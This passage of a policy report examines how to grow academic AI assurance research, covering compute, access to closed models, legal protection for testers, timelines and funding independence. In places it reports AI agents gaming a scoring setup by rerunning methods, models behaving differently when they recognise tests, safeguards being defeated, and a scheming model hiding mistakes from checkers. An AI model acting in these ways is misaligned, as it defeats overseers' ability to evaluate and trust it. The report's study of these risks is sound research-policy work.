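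The sample probably overstates the field's interest in human studies, since most participants came through one multidisciplinary conference and the interviewees volunteered. This bias matters less for the findings on barriers, because people who want to do such studies are the ones who know what stops them. Bo and colleagues recommend co-supervision, visiting posts and funded rotations, in which a student spends time in another group. They also want funders to allow for the higher cost of human research. A funding call that offers every PhD student the same small research budget will mostly produce work that needs only a computer.

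### Four ways to get and keep supervisors

The quickest way to add supervisors is to buy out the teaching of professors in related subjects, such as software verification or medical statistics, so that they can spend a year learning about AI. If each year costs £100,000, £1m would pay for ten professors. If only half of them continue with the subject, the field gains five supervisors for £200,000 each. They already have permanent jobs, and they could take students in 2028 instead of 2035. Myers found that scientists rarely move far from their existing work, so a buy-out is unlikely to turn a database researcher into an expert on language models.

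New faculty posts are slower and cost about £1m each over five years, but they can attract people from companies and from abroad, and they give postdocs a reason to stay. The funder should pay only if the university promises to continue the post afterwards. Otherwise the funder is paying for a five-year contract, and the professor will start looking for another job in year four.

Joint posts let a researcher work for a company and a university at the same time. Anca Dragan, for example, directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and is an associate professor at Berkeley. Students gain a supervisor who knows how frontier models behave, at little cost to the public. But researchers who depend on a company for most of their income shouldn't serve as independent evaluators of its models. A public funder that supports a joint post could require that the researcher spend two full days a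 week at the university, be free to publish university work without the company's approval, and take no part in public assessments of the company.

Retention pay is the hardest to use well, because the funder can't tell who is about to leave. Suppose it gives ten professors an extra £150,000 a year each. If two would otherwise have left, it is spending £750,000 a year for each one it kept. It could save money by matching only actual offers, but then every professor would have a reason to seek one. Smaller sums spent on research staff, reduced teaching and help with grant applications would benefit those who stay as well as those who might leave, and would produce more research than a higher salary. But they won't keep a professor whose experiments need computing power that only companies have.

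## Giving universities compute and access to frontier models

A professor who studies AI risk may lack compute, a suitable model to study, or permission to study it properly. *Compute* is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model, so researchers can examine and change them. The leading companies keep their best models closed. Outsiders can send questions to a closed model through a website or a paid programming interface (an API), but some research needs more access than that.

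Compute and model access cannot substitute for each other. A thousand GPUs won't let a university inspect the internals of a closed model, and a research group can't use the weights of a large open model without enough compute to load them.

| Research | Compute | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying small neural networks | A few GPUs | Only the network itself |
| Proofs about software | Little, plus credits for an AI model that writes proofs | Public interface |
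| Interpretability | A few GPUs for small models, dozens for the largest | Open weights |
| Training models to misbehave, to test safety methods | Enough to retrain a model many times | Open weights |
| Estimating how often an agent fails | Payment for thousands or millions of test runs | Public interface, with permission to provoke failures |
| Checking a developer's safety case | Little | Internal documents, safeguards and unreleased versions |

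The hospital's agent probably runs on a closed model. A university could use an open-weight model to study why agents delete records, but the hospital would still need to know whether the findings apply to the model it bought.

### What academics have

The best-known figures come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their university's machines three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and 41% could not connect several machines for one job. One American liberal arts college had only four GPUs, all in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to get 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

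The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students, so the percentages are rough. But a much larger count gives nearly the same answer. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language technology. Among the 2025 papers that gave enough detail, the median set-up could do 1,248 trillion calculations a second, almost exactly the peak speed of four A100s, the GPU that has been standard in university data centres. Some of those papers had company authors, so the median for universities alone is probably lower.

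The median had been 91 trillion in 2020, so it grew about 14-fold in five years. Allen and Taufer report that the compute used to train notable AI models doubles roughly every five months, which would be about 4,000-fold growth over five years. The first figure measures hardware speed and the second measures the total computation in a training run, but no adjustment for this difference would close the gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks notable models, found none from academia among those of 2024.

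### Is compute what holds research back?

GPU capacity may make little difference to how often the average paper is cited. Chen and colleagues ranked papers by citations within their topic and year, and found that papers with ten times as much GPU capacity ranked only 3.5 percentile points higher. Adding GPU capacity to their other variables explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation in citations. The fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84% to 90% of the total capacity but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

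Other studies have found mixed results. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 first authors. It found that compute rises with citations and national funding, but is not strongly related to whether researchers work in a university or a company. An earlier study by Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, cited in *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), found that scientists' social connections explained whether they took up AI better than access to compute did.

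All this evidence covers only the papers that researchers managed to write. Someone with four GPUs picks a question that four GPUs can answer, and may write a much-cited paper about it, but the experiment that needed 400 never appears in the data. Most respondents to a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. Citations are also weak evidence of whether a result would hold for a frontier model.

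A funder shouldn't expect much from giving every group more GPUs. Work on specifications, statistics and proofs about small networks can mostly continue with the compute universities already have. A lack of compute does hold back experiments that train many models or load very large ones.

### What one experiment costs

Pythia is a family of open-weight language models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, created so that others could study how models change during training. If an interpretability team finds a pattern inside the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B and wants to know whether training always produces it, the team has to train the model again.

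EleutherAI used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues found settings that need only four A100s for 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. With ordinary settings, the same four GPUs would take 41 days. An engineer who can find the better settings is therefore worth more to the team than four extra GPUs, and funders who buy hardware should pay for the engineer too.

In 2024, reserving a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, or $45 per GPU per day. At that rate, one run costs about $3,200. Buying the machine cost less than $200,000, which brings the cost of a run below $1,000 if the machine is always busy, before electricity and staff.

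A single run would use about 0.5% of the Alignment Project's average grant of £450,000 (about $600,000). But one run can't separate the effect of the training data from chance, so the team might want ten runs on each of three versions of the data.

| Model | One run, rented | 30 runs, rented | Time for 30 runs on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | $3,200 | $96,000 | 18 months |
| Pythia-6.9B | $30,000 | $910,000 | 14 years |

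A two-year grant could cover the experiment on the smaller model, but the wait would take up most of the two years. The experiment on the larger model costs more than the whole grant, even though that model, with 6.9 billion parameters, is only 4% of the size of GPT-3.

Studying a finished model is much cheaper than training one, but it takes a lot of memory. Four A100 GPUs have 320 GB in total. At two bytes per parameter, that holds at most 160 billion parameters, with no room left for the calculations. A trillion-parameter model would need 25 A100s just to load. Researchers can compress the model, but that alters the numbers they want to study.

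### Public supercomputers

Public supercomputers suit experiments like these because a team needs many GPUs for a short time. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training Pythia-1B takes about 32 GPU-days on H100s. The 30 runs that would occupy a typical academic's GPUs for 18 months would take about four hours on all of Isambard-AI's chips. Researchers apply to UKRI for time, with a quick route for small projects and competitions for big ones. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

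The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF has run as a pilot since January 2024. It combines government supercomputers with computing and model access that companies donate. According to Allen and Taufer, it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35m for an operations centre to work out how a permanent version should run. But Trišović and Sivaloganathan point out that no law yet makes the resource permanent.

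An older NSF program, ACCESS, has the most useful entry rule for a young field. Newcomers can quickly get a small allocation of time on national machines, and only large requests go through competitive review. Even so, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of these machines' users between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027.

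Assurance teams compete for time on machines like these with everyone who wants to build better AI. A government could reserve a share of each machine for assurance teams. One per cent of Isambard-AI is 54 GPUs all year round, enough to train Pythia-1B about 600 times. Reserving that share would cost very little compared with a new machine, and a small panel could approve requests within days.

### Credits and donated computing

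Funders can also include compute in a grant, so winners don't have to apply for it separately. The Alignment Project offered up to £5m in Amazon cloud credits alongside its cash, and AI Forge promises cloud computing and model credits.

The kind of support seems to matter. Trišović and Sivaloganathan examined 104,226 scientific papers and found that those with cloud or API credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models. Papers with donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to use them, and more likely to modify a model rather than use it unchanged. Researchers may have asked for the support that suited their plans, so the credits did not necessarily change which models they chose. Either way, credits are a reasonable way to fund tests of closed models but a poor way to fund interpretability research.

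OpenAI and Anthropic both give outside researchers API credits. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 per project, which would buy about 750 simulated hospital tasks if each cost £1. If the agent completed all 750 without failing, that would show only that it fails less than about once in 250 tasks. That is enough for a pilot study, but a hospital would need much stronger evidence. The company also chooses who gets the credits, so public money should pay for any test that the company might not like.

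The largest gift so far is from the chip company Nvidia, which in October 2026 pledged computing worth $50m a year for five years, or $250m in total, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider British AI safety and security research community, and the rest to BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial College London for work on agents and robots. Researchers will use the computing through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain.

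Each year's instalment of $50m (about £37m) is worth more than the Alignment Project's entire budget of £27m. At the 2024 rental price, it would pay for about 3,000 A100s for a year. But Nvidia set that value itself, and providing the computing may cost it much less. The gift also does not cover salaries. If 200 British researchers did this kind of work, each would have $250,000 of computing a year, and many would struggle to use that much. A government could make the gift far more useful by also paying for engineers and postdocs.

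How much assurance research gets done will depend on the terms attached to the compute, because BOLD and SOFAIR are not assurance laboratories and almost any improvement to an agent can be described as making it safer. Whoever allocates the compute, ideally UKRI or AISI with no vote for Nvidia, should ask each applicant which safety claim the work would test.

### Graded access to closed models

No amount of compute lets an outsider examine a closed model properly. Companies could offer access in steps, according to what a study needs:

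- With the *public interface*, researchers can ask questions and read the answers.
- A *research interface* would add a fixed version of the model that the company promises not to change, higher limits on use, and the option to switch off safeguards that hide what the model can do.
- With *internal access*, researchers could read the model's unedited reasoning and run probes on its internal numbers, on the company's own computers.
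- With *full access*, they would also see the weights and the training records, and could question the staff.

Researchers studying the hospital's agent could use the public interface to count how often it deletes records in simulated tasks. To compare this month's agent with last month's, they would need access to fixed versions. To find out whether the agent spares records only because it recognises a test, they would want to see its reasoning and internal numbers. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of an expert discussion at a British defence think tank, supports deeper access for that reason.

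The same experts warned that outsiders could leak trade secrets, create openings for hackers or misuse what they learn. These are serious objections to handing out weights, since one stolen copy would make a closed model permanently available. They are much weaker objections to a research interface, because a fixed version of a model already on sale reveals almost nothing new, though researchers given access without safeguards need some vetting. A public funder should probably press for many university teams to get the research interface and a few to get internal access.

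Even government testers can't always verify that a developer has fixed a flaw. AISI found a way around all the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not run the tests needed to confirm that the final version was secure. A university team that reported a flaw would be in an even weaker position to check the fix.

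Testers can also have material they need to keep secret. A hospital cannot send real patient files to a developer, and a developer who sees the test questions could train the model to pass them. Some groups are working on set-ups that hide the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the trials so far, which have been tiny. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran one with Anthropic and AISI, using GPT-2 in place of a frontier model and five rows of data in place of a confidential biosecurity test. A trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept the evaluator's questions from Google, but the partners published the method without a score. Making this work on a full-size model would be a good university project, because hospitals and developers would both benefit and neither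 would have to trust the other.

### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test a closed model often have to break its terms of use, for example by asking for dangerous instructions to see whether it refuses. The company can close their accounts or, in principle, sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a *safe harbour*, promising not to take legal action against researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws.

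A safe harbour costs almost nothing and would help small universities most, because they have no lawyers to negotiate for them. It would also protect researchers whose findings embarrass the company, whereas an access programme lets the company choose friendlier researchers.

The main argument against such protection is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher, and the two may type identical requests. If companies had to wait for proof of bad faith before closing accounts, they would close some too late. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance. That would deal with most impostors, but it would exclude some independent testers. A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors, so complete protection would require a change in the law.

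A research council could now negotiate a single agreement with each developer that covers all its grant-holders, with a named contact, a deadline for fixing flaws and a right to publish afterwards. Without such an agreement, each university has to ask for permission separately, and developers can refuse without explanation.

### How Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1

AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, but no law entitles it to test a model. In 2024, a committee of MPs found that the institute, then new, had been unable to get some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). Relations later improved, and AISI came to test most leading models early.

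American policy put this arrangement at risk. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 approved companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

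On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. For the first time, AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before its release. In a letter to MPs quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

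Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had given no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear whether the company was following a request or making its own decision.

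Britain regained at least some access in October. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. According to the Indian Express, he said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" must be realistic about how permanent any outcome is.

A Commons committee has since called for a law. It counted the lack of legal power to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks and delay a model's release. On 1 December the government was still relying on persuasion. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asks companies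 to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

A British law would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there, and the US government could forbid an American company to comply. Britain's best protection may be that AISI is useful to developers. Its team can defeat a model's safeguards in six hours, so developers have good reason to want its help before a model goes on sale.

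Universities have much less to bargain with, so their funders should plan for them to lose access. A doctoral student who needs one particular closed model for four years could lose the thesis because of a decision in Washington. It is safer to build the main experiment around an open-weight model that the university has already downloaded, which nobody can switch off, and to treat tests on closed models as an extra, though the student would learn less about the newest systems. AISI could partly make up for this by taking on a few university researchers at a time to run their own tests with its access, and by negotiating, before they start, their right to publish the results.

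## Moving faster than a field normally forms

Universities plan around degrees and appointments, while AI developers release a new model every few months. A doctoral student can therefore lose her thesis topic if newer models settle the question before she finishes, even if the model she is studying remains available.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a *time horizon*. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at about seven months.

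| Step | Time | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision under NSF's STRIDE Ventures scheme | 7 weeks | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Alignment Project, from call to winners | about 7 months | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| One AI Forge project | 1 year | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| PhD | 4 years | 13 | 7 |
| From starting a PhD to a first lectureship | 7 years | 23 | 12 |
| Building a university department | about 10 years | 33 | 17 |

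Thirteen doublings would multiply the horizon by about 10,000, from 27 hours to about 140 years of one person's working time. At the older rate, the horizon would grow about 116-fold over the same PhD, to a year and a half of work. For a department, the calculation gives 33 doublings, a ten-billion-fold increase, which is too far to extrapolate meaningfully.

The trend may also overstate what AI can do outside tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines companies' published records of their staff's work with AI. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and unclear instructions. Extrapolating from METR's tests would predict the same success rate on tasks more than 30 times as long. A 32-fold gap is five doublings, a delay of only 18 months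 at METR's rate, but Naam argues that AI is also improving much more slowly at real work.

How much AI agents improve during a PhD depends on the success rate a user needs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026 on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about 54 minutes in March and 141 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. At 80% success, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 17 in October, a doubling roughly every 19 months. These are rough estimates from four numbers, but they suggest that the length of task agents can complete could double nearly ten times during a PhD at 50% success, and fewer than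 three times at 80%.

For some research, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time is good enough. If the agent writes a bad proof, a proof checker rejects it and the agent tries again. No such checker exists for an argument that a hospital's agent is safe, so someone has to find any mistakes in it.

### What will still be useful in four years

Results about a single model go out of date fastest. If the hospital's supplier replaces the agent every four months, a team that spends a year measuring how often the agent deletes records will publish findings about a model three versions old. The hospital would have to repeat all the tests on the new version.

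The statistics behind those tests will not go out of date. The 3/n limit on the failure rate after n clean trials applies to next year's agent as well as this year's, if the agent doesn't recognise the tests. Proof methods last too. Reluplex, the 2017 tool for verifying neural networks, extends the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947 to solve planning problems. The 2009 seL4 proof was still useful in a helicopter eight years later.

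Tools fall somewhere in between. A simulated hospital can test many generations of agents, but only if someone maintains it and makes the tests harder as models improve. A linear probe usually has to be retrained for each new model, though the method for training it carries over.

Work on automating proofs has become outdated. A student who started a PhD on it in 2024 would have seen Claude write proofs for 123 software libraries before she graduated. If she had learned to write specifications instead, automated proofs would have made her more useful. Directed programmes can respond to changes in what AI can do faster than a student can change her thesis. ARIA responded by redesigning Safeguarded AI, and DARPA revises AI Forge's challenges every six months.

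Funders could ask each applicant what others could still use once the model being studied is no longer available. They could also require teams to release their tests as programs that anyone can run on the next model. A study that took a year would then still be useful for later models if repeating it took only a week.

### Where the months go

Suppose a university team has an idea for such a test. If the funder holds one call a year, the team waits six months on average for the next deadline. The decision takes seven months, hiring a postdoc takes six and the research takes 18, so the result arrives after 37 months. A decision in seven weeks would save more than five months, and a call that is always open would save six. If the researcher were already employed, the team would save another six and finish in about 20 months, even though the research would still take 18.

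Fast Grants is the best-known attempt to speed up grant decisions. The economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, started it in April 2020 to fund research on Covid-19. Scientists could fill in the form in under half an hour, and the first winners heard within 48 hours. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), the founders reported that 64% of the recipients surveyed said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said it had sped up their work by a few months.

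The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just received a grant tend to rate it favourably. Fast Grants could also fund virologists who already had laboratories and didn't need training, an advantage that an assurance programme lacks. Its record is good evidence that fast funding helps people who are ready to start, but only weak evidence that such funding creates a field.

NSF's STRIDE Ventures scheme, which makes decisions in seven weeks, is a more realistic model for a government than a scheme that decides in 48 hours, because it leaves time for two or three outside reviews and a check for conflicts of interest.

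A rolling call is hard to run because reviewers can't rank a proposal from March against one that will arrive in November. They need a fixed standard, and if they set it too low, the money runs out by summer. Releasing a quarter of the budget every three months would mostly solve this. Applicants would wait six weeks on average for the next decision round, compared with six months under an annual call.

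Recruiting specialists from nearby fields saves the most time, because it replaces a four-year PhD with a few months of learning. A formal methods researcher can already write specifications, a safety engineer can build a safety case and a statistician can estimate the rate of rare failures. People can switch quickly. At OpenAI, for example, the time researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires and partly because existing staff changed subject.

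A university can't reassign its professors as a company can, and OpenAI's staff already understood language models. Newcomers can make serious mistakes. For example, a statistician might treat 1,000 test runs as independent when the model had detected that most of them were tests. Each newcomer needs a partner who knows how models behave, so the small number of people already in the field also limits how fast it can recruit.

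### What haste costs

A reviewer with ten minutes for each proposal will probably rely on the applicant's reputation. Quick schemes therefore tend to favour familiar names, which is a serious fault in a programme meant to enlarge a field. Funders can hide applicants' names during the first reading, or reserve half the money for people who have never held a grant on AI safety. They can also keep quick grants small, perhaps £50,000, and review larger follow-up grants properly. A bad choice then wastes little money, and reviewers of the follow-up grant can judge the results of the first.

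Short grants are another cost of haste, though not one that professors seem to mind much. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American professors hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. They estimated that the value of a grant of A dollars over D years is roughly proportional to

A^0.8 × D^0.2.

By this formula, a funder could halve a grant's length and keep it just as attractive by raising its amount by 19%. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and only slightly.

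Short grants may still do harm. Myers and Tham asked professors, whose salaries usually continue when a grant ends, but not the postdocs they hire. A postdoc on a 12-month contract starts looking for another job after about six months. A funder in a hurry could decide within weeks and still pay for three years.

Some loss of quality may be worth accepting if the research arrives earlier. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company whose safety research reduces every later danger, so the same knowledge protects more when it comes sooner. The model concerns a company's compute rather than university grants, and Gan assumes the risks instead of estimating them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated after 11 weeks inside Anthropic that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier,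 with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That leaves less time to check each AI model before it helps build the next. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust.

### AI agents as safety researchers

A funder could also spend less on people and buy AI labour. The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study that Chen, Wen and Kirchner did in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They asked AI agents to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models of two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a document.

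Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and tried again. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

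Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean of these shares. Because the shares are multiplied together, a method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on one test and none on another scored zero. This made it hard for an agent to succeed by exploiting one weak test.

The agents found methods that worked on all ten failures. The methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the humans 20%.

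Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unfair to the humans. The human researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of so many scores also overstates how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score were typically five points, the top score would be about 13 points too high.

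Some of the improvement also came with worse instruction-following. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each method had to pass a check that it had not damaged the model's general abilities, but the check would miss a drop of about ten points. A hospital might not want an agent that follows instructions less reliably, even if it lies less.

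A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same method to get a better score by chance, and none of the cheating produced a winning method. However, the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and the monitor might have missed agents that tried harder.

None of these objections changes the price. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the GPUs. One human idea cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour. When a failure already has good tests, a university that pays a postdoc to try training methods by hand is probably wasting money.

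But someone has to write the tests, and each failure needs several independent ones, because the methods the agents developed for a single test didn't carry over to others. Nobody has such tests for an agent that destroys patient records by merging files. A grant to build them would let AI agents do much of the work that follows.

AI labour can be expensive. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of agents in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 at list prices. An average Alignment Project grant, about $600,000, would cover that level of use by one person for 250 days. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

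### Can AI choose what to study?

Choosing research ideas is harder to automate than testing them, because nobody can score a choice straight away. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure how well models choose by asking them which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which the researchers felt confident.

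Claude Fable 5, the best model in the study, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match them 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

A test with 92 pairs can't rank models finely. Someone tossing a coin would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so even Fable 5's score is hard to tell from guessing.

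The human figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, hardly better than chance, and much of the later rise came from keeping only the clearest cases. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that the models had been allowed little reasoning. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the experts' agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

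According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is close to the work a funder of assurance would want to pay for.

### Whether to keep training people

Some researchers conclude that training people is now too slow. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers holds back alignment research, and that automating some of it is already practical. If a student starts a degree in 2027, agents may be able to do everything she learned by the time she graduates. Even human guidance may add little. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally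 well.

Others expect people who can specify research tasks and judge the results to become scarcer as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose a result takes 40 hours to produce and ten to check, so one person can finish one every 50 hours. If AI produces the results, the same person can check five in that time, and buying more AI agents would not raise that number. Another trained checker would then add five times as many results as another researcher did before.

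The disagreement is about whether AI will soon be able to do the checking too. Funders could find out for less than it costs to train a single class of students. They could take 100 research reports written by AI, plant a serious mistake in half of them, and have experts, students and AI models look for the mistakes, with AI helping some of the people. If 20 experts each read 20 reports in a week, every report would get four readings for less than £100,000. The case for new PhD places would be much weaker if AI alone caught as many mistakes as the experts, and stronger if experts with AI help caught far more than either did alone.

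The experiment leaves a large gap because it doesn't test for scheming, which *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates from the ordinary difficulty of evaluating AI's work. A scheming model could hide a mistake on purpose, perhaps more skilfully than whoever planted the test mistakes, and an AI checker with the same aims could let it pass. Success at finding planted mistakes would therefore justify handing routine checks to AI well before it justified letting AI check its own successors.

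Funders should also test how well people and models can predict which research will be useful. AISI could ask several models and a panel of experts to predict which of the Alignment Project's 60 projects will produce something that another team uses, then compare the predictions with the results in two years. Sixty projects are too few to detect small differences in accuracy, but enough to show whether either group predicts well.

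Until such results arrive, it would be risky to stop training people. A funder can buy more AI labour within a day, but if it cancels its PhD places in 2027 and restores them in 2029, the restored places will produce no graduates until 2033. Students also do research while they train, so the public gets some of the benefit before they graduate. The argument for continuing is weakest where a thesis would consist of trying many methods against an existing test. It is much stronger for a student who spends the first year in a hospital, working out with doctors what an agent must never do to a patient's record, and the next three finding out whether anyone can verify that the agent won't do it.

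## Keeping the money independent and steady

A student who spends four years finding out whether a hospital can trust its AI agent needs four years of funding and the freedom to report that the agent fails. She can't count on either, because the US government has cut or redirected research money with little warning, and AI developers now help pay for some public programmes.

### What companies add

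OpenAI gave £5.6m of the Alignment Project's £27m, enough for about 12 of its 60 grants at their average size. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project, and UK AISI can offer grant winners credits for cloud computing and closed models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant only pays for more of the proposals experts had already reviewed, and does not influence how AISI selects projects.

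The timing makes this believable, since OpenAI joined late in the first round. The same would be harder to show for a second round, because AISI would know which donors it hoped to keep. AISI also offers winners venture capital from private funders, and an investor who owns part of a team's start-up has a direct interest in the team's safety method being found to work.

### Does company money change the research?

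The closest evidence on AI covers which models researchers use, not what they conclude. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that the rate of open-weight model use, usually about 82%, differed by only 3.8 percentage points between papers with and without company credits. The gap halved once they allowed for the size of the models. Among papers whose authors' countries they knew, it shrank to 1.1 points, which could be chance. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. Part of the effect is also automatic, because OpenAI's credits buy access only to OpenAI's models. Trišović and Sivaloganathan disclose funding from Microsoft and credits from OpenAI.

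Company-funded work is also cited more. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. About 10% of those from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding. Of these, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. This may be because companies choose to fund researchers who were already doing well.

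Social media research is a better example of how industry ties can skew a whole field. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% mentioned any. Ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. The definition of a tie is broad, so a paper counts if even one of its authors recently wrote another paper with a Microsoft employee. By that standard, hardly anyone in AI assurance would be independent. But the difference between topics is harder to dismiss, because the same definition applied to all of them.

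A company can produce such a pattern without asking anyone to change a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, an earlier article by Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to give answers it likes, then doesn't interfere with their work. For example, an AI developer could fund only teams that test agents on short tasks, where rare failures seldom appear. The published research would then be too reassuring, even though every team was honest.

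Company money can't explain every gap in AI research, though. Strauss and colleagues found only six papers from companies and 16 from universities on how AI systems influence people's behaviour, and none from either on addiction to these systems.
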